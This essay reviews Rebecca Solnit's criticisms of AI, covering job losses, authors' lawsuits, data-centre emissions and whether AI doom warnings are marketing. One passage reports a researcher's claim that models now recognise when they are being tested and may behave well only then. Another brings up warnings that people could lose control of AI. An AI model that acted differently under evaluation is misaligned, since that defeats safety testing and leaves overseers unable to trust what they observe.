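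The evidence on jobs is worrying but hard to interpret. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and mentions AI as a possible cause.

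The timing makes it hard to blame AI for all of this. The decline began in 2023, and as late as October 2025 the best agent could complete only one freelance project in forty. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic probably explain some of the early losses. AI could still have contributed, because it can speed up parts of a job long before it can do a whole project, and managers may then leave vacancies unfilled. They may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve.

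Solnit complains that AI does the work badly and that it takes people's jobs. Both can be true if bosses replace workers with machines that do the work badly, and the writer and activist Cory Doctorow explains why they might. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, Doctorow (2026) says that AI can't do the jobs it is replacing, but that an AI salesman only has to convince the boss that it can. He thinks bosses are easy to convince because they resent employees who tell them their plans are illegal, impossible or dangerous. Investors don't need to believe in the product either, as long as they can sell their shares before others lose faith. And where a few companies control a market, they can make their products worse without losing customers, who have nowhere else to go.

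Doctorow's mechanism seems most plausible where the people who suffer from bad work can't easily leave, as with insurers and customer service lines. The accusations against UnitedHealth, if true, fit this well, because the insurer saves money when it wrongly denies care and a sick patient in her eighties can't easily switch. Ford is closer to a counterexample, because its customers notice bad work and can buy another make of car. Faults also cost Ford money in repairs and recalls, so it had good reason to bring its engineers back.

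He also overstates his case when he says flatly that AI can't do the jobs. It can do 41.3 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which is less than half but too many to dismiss as a confidence trick. The white-collar report doesn't match his picture of bosses firing productive workers either, since the problem it found was too little hiring.

Solnit's point about wages would apply even if AI worked well. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, crash less than human drivers do but still take work from them. Workers have more to lose from AI that does their jobs well, because employers then have no reason to rehire them, whereas bad AI mostly harms the customers, patients and clients who rely on it. The failures in Solnit's newsletter support her claim that the industry exaggerates better than they support her argument about who gets the money, which would become more urgent if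 the industry's promises came true.

### Authors' books

Solnit's fellow writers have an additional grievance because companies copied their books to train AI without asking or paying them. The best-known American case is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he held that this did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of millions of pirated copies. That September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

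The settlement compensates authors and publishers for piracy. By Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of a novel can train a model on it without paying the novelist anything more, even if the model produces novels that compete with hers. He compared the authors' worry about competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison two days later, in a similar case against Meta, because a model, unlike a schoolchild, can flood the market with books. He ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence that its model hurt their sales, but he wrote that training on books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

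## Warnings that AI could destroy humanity

Solnit's newsletter of 19 September 2026, *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, opens with the fear that AI could destroy humanity. Eleven days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were rushing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and were "gambling with our lives". He also said that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

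The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given much the same warning before. But Coxon had just left one of the companies he accused, and some of its current employees agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

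Solnit quotes Coxon at length, then reports that some people suggested his resignation was a publicity stunt, without saying whether she shares the suspicion. She writes that it "says a lot about the status" of the AI companies that anyone would think so. She adds that such a stunt might work because destructive power is still power, and many people find power exciting. Her point about trust would hold whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. Oddly, distrust of the industry led people to doubt a man who had resigned to denounce it.

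Next, Solnit passes on a point from her "climate associates", who told her there was no need to speculate about AI destroying the world because data centres are already burning huge amounts of fossil fuel. She concludes that people should look at "the destruction afoot right now" instead of dangers that may come later. It's slightly unclear whether this is their view or hers, but it seems fair to treat it as hers. She goes on to accuse the companies in her own voice, and in November she wrote that AI people "seem to like the idea" of a danger out of a science fiction film while they drag everyone into a familiar one, climate change. The argument also fits her other commitments, since she sits on the boards of Oil Change International and Third Act, two groups that campaign on climate.

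The argument has three steps:

1. Data centres are doing serious harm to the climate now.
2. The catastrophe that Coxon fears is only a possibility.
3. So people should pay attention to the present harm instead.

### How much data centres emit

Solnit's main example for the first step comes from the climate journalist Michael Thomas. Amazon plans a data centre campus in Pecos County, Texas, with its own 35-turbine, 7.65-gigawatt gas plant. CTV News gives the same figures and adds that this is larger than any gas plant now operating in the United States, though a 9.2-gigawatt plant is planned in Ohio. The developer proposed to emit 33.2 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to the *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* from TCEQ, the state environmental regulator. *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* (Webb, 2026) reports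 that the regulator approved the emissions. For comparison, the dirtiest American power plant in 2024, a coal plant in Alabama, emitted a little over 20 million tons of carbon dioxide.

In metric units, the Texas limit is about 30 million tonnes. The world emitted 57.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, so the plant could add about 0.05 per cent. That is still a very large amount for one site, equivalent to nearly 5 per cent of Canada's emissions, according to Inside Climate News.

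The plant will probably emit less than its limit, because few plants reach their limits and a data centre that relies on its own gas supply needs spare turbines. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that developers have to build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than they need. If that applies in Pecos County, the campus would use between 4.5 and 5.9 gigawatts. However, the limit covers only emissions at the site, and gas wells and pipelines elsewhere leak methane, a powerful greenhouse gas.

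In her November newsletter, Solnit quoted a *Guardian* report that data centres would produce 70 per cent more carbon emissions within four years. The figure comes from the IEA's World Energy Outlook for 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The outlook's matching figure for electricity, roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, is from its Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on governments' present policies (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). Those policies may change, so the emissions figure isn't quite a forecast, though people often call it one. The agency said of the previous year's scenarios that none was a forecast (IEA, *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*).

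A rise of 70 per cent also means little without a starting point. IEA analysts writing for RiEnergia put emissions from data centres' electricity at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a 70 per cent rise would bring that to about 306 million. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels worldwide this year, so data centres would go from roughly 0.5 per cent of the current total to 0.8 per cent. The 180 million figure is a little out of date, and the share in 2030 may be closer to 1 per cent.

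Solnit writes that AI could be like "a big new nation with a big new carbon footprint". The comparison is about right for electricity, because data centres in 2030 would use as much as Japan does now, according to Carbon Brief. It's too strong for carbon. Data centres would emit 306 million tonnes, close to the United Kingdom's present emissions, but more than half of that isn't new, and much of it comes from ordinary computing. Carbon Brief cites an estimate that AI will account for 35 to 50 per cent of data centres' power use by 2030. That would make AI responsible for about 110 to 150 million tonnes, which is closer to the Netherlands' emissions.

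A better reason for alarm is that emissions have only just begun to fall. The Global Carbon Project expects them to drop by 0.4 per cent this year, or about 150 million tonnes, partly because of the oil shock from the Iran war. The increase from data centres by 2030 would cancel most of a drop that size. Gas plants also last for decades. The companies often build them to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and an environmental campaigner quoted by Webb complains that the Texas grid, with its growing share of wind, solar and batteries, would be much cleaner. Amazon says it will move the campus to the grid when it can, is looking into on-site solar power and batteries, and still intends to reach net-zero emissions by 2040.

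Solnit also quotes the climate writer Bill McKibben, who says that the extent of the climate disaster AI is becoming "can hardly be overstated". IEA analysts had written that fears of AI supercharging climate change "appear overstated", as do hopes that AI alone will solve the problem. They wrote before the rush to build private gas plants, but the agency's 2026 projection is still modest, at around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity sector. Data centres are a growing problem that governments could do much more about, but they are a long way from destroying the earth, so the first step of Solnit's argument holds only in a less dramatic form.

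### Whether AI could make up for its emissions

Defenders of AI often say that it will help to solve climate change. Solnit calls this a "glib excuse" because, she says, the solutions already exist and people "just need to act on them". Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, largely supports her claim that the solutions exist. In his foreword to the agency's *World Energy Outlook* (2025), he wrote that the options for cutting emissions substantially are "well understood and, in many cases, cost effective".

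But much of what AI could do for the climate is help people act on those solutions, for example by fitting more wind and solar power into a grid or detecting methane leaks. The IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by the equivalent of about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2035 (Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025)). The agency expected data centres to account for less than 1.5 per cent, under a third of the possible cut.

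AI's energy use is much more certain than the energy it could save. Energy companies told the IEA that they lack the digital skills to use AI more, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a sector struggling to adopt the tools at all. The IEA also thinks economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which might cancel out the 3 per cent of energy that it thinks known uses of AI could save.

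If Solnit means that AI has nothing to add, she is wrong, but she is right that the promise of future emissions cuts is a poor excuse for building a new gas plant. Software that spots methane leaks doesn't need the largest models, and a company can't offset its emissions today with cuts that other companies may never make.

### Present harm and future catastrophe

The second step contrasts a harm that is happening with one that might happen, but Solnit's two main numbers are also about the future. Amazon's plant is still a plan, and the 70 per cent is a projection for 2030. She can still say that scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet, so they can predict the harm with some confidence. Nobody can predict with anything like that confidence what a superintelligence would do.

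Still, a speculative danger isn't necessarily unlikely, and Coxon's fears rest partly on things that have already happened. He told Axios that models now "know when they're being tested", which makes safety tests less informative because a model may behave well only during the test. He also mentioned recent cyber incidents at AI companies. This is evidence about how well developers can control what they build, though it doesn't show that extinction is coming.

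The two dangers differ in scale as well as certainty. Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, says that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could (Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). Even a small chance of everyone dying deserves serious effort. But there has to be some reason to think the chance isn't negligible, or the same reasoning would put any imaginable disaster ahead of every real one.

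Solnit's third step is the weakest, because people can worry about both future catastrophe and present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Politicians may be different, since a legislature that spends its session on superintelligence has less time for present issues such as power plants.

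Yet people who fear for the climate and people who fear superintelligence would both welcome a limit on building data centres, because the most advanced models need enormous ones. In August, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced what amounted to a moratorium on data centre approvals so that the state's electricity regulators could audit proposed projects. His reasons had more to do with household bills and water than with the climate or superintelligence.

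### Doom as marketing

Gebru goes further than Solnit's passage on Coxon. She thinks the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. People who believe this will give the good guys money and power. She told Duran that the companies were "amping up this rhetoric" because they wanted defence contracts and were about to sell shares to the public.

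This is a good explanation of why a company would warn about a technology and still raise billions to build it. It doesn't require anyone to lie, because someone can be truly frightened and also notice that the fear is good for business. Gebru compares the billionaires' fear of AI to their worries about bunkers and the end of the world, and Duran says they already have an apocalyptic mindset.

The theory fits Coxon less well. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left after four months and his shares needed six to start vesting. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that he was willing to lose money for his beliefs. It's good evidence, though not perfect, because he still owns shares in OpenAI, which could become more valuable if people generally believe AI is immensely powerful. But he had also publicly called OpenAI irresponsible,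 so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote it.

Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers are more frightened than they admit in public. If so, their public warnings are the opposite of hype. The only evidence is his word and that of colleagues who agree with him. He was less critical of Anthropic in his Axios interview than in his post, saying he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners.

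Another problem with Gebru's theory is that it can explain almost anything. In the same answer, she said the companies had used talk of doom to prepare for selling shares and were "now" using it as an excuse not to sell them. Anthropic went public two weeks later. If a warning is marketing whether it comes before a share sale or delays one, nothing a company does could count against the theory.

Solnit had that share sale in mind when she wrote on 19 November that Anthropic's prospectus "threatens colossal disaster" while offering "the sun, the moon, and the stars". The warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of either marketing or sincerity, because American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if a company leaves one out. The law doesn't require utopian promises, so those are better grounds for her suspicion. The promises and warnings are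 compatible, since a technology powerful enough to cure many diseases might also be powerful enough to do terrible damage.

Solnit refers her readers to a New Yorker article by the historian Jill Lepore for the case against the utopia. Lepore said in an earlier interview with Kane (2026), *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, that technology leaders read a lot of science fiction but read it badly. She is less interested in robots that seize power than in a society that hands power to machines "owned by corporations, owned by people who we did not elect". This is close to Solnit's complaint about unaccountable owners. It suggests that the film Solnit mocks and the politics she fears overlap, because a company that lost control of a very powerful system would already have been unaccountable.

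A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false, but it is a good reason to look for other sources, and there are many. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that Coxon echoed concerns from both inside and outside the industry. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academic researchers in AI, have warned for years that people could lose control of it. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

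Gebru would answer that rich men have paid for much of the recent alarm. She names Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, who has funded work on existential risk and also invested in Anthropic. His money may help explain which warnings the public hears. It can't explain Turing's warning, and we can't use it to judge whether Bengio and Russell are right.

### What would count as sincerity

Solnit notes that people were suspicious in September when the AI companies' chief executives suddenly sounded willing to slow down and accept regulation. Such statements are easy to make, and they would count for more if a company gave up something it wanted. Two events in November bear on whether Anthropic has done so.

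On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objecting that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so a signature doesn't necessarily mean the signer expects a catastrophe.

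The broken commitment is the most serious of these charges, because a promise to pause is worth little if the company withdraws it when competition gets tougher. But it doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders are pretending to be afraid. They may believe that someone will build superintelligence anyway and that it had better be them. This is Gebru's story about the good guys, and people can sincerely believe it and still be reckless. The statement makes it harder to dismiss talk of catastrophe as company publicity, since a group best known for such talk was attacking the company just before its share sale.

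On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. Anthropic had already sold its shares, so the announcement can't have been meant to raise the offering price, and new shareholders don't usually welcome a delay.

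The sacrifice may be small, though. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A sceptic could add that a company still advertises its product when it pauses because the product is so powerful. The release pause is perhaps the better evidence, since rivals could take customers from a company with nothing new to sell, but the size of the sacrifice depends on how long the pause lasts.

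A harder test would be whether Anthropic supported a law that let an outside body inspect its models and stop its training runs. If the company lobbied for such a law in public and private, and kept doing so when the law threatened its lead, that would be hard to explain as marketing. If it praised regulation in general but fought each actual bill, Solnit's distrustful readers would have been right about the company, though they could still be wrong about the danger. Fortune complained that Coxon proposed no remedy of this kind and mainly appealed to other researchers to ask for different conditions.
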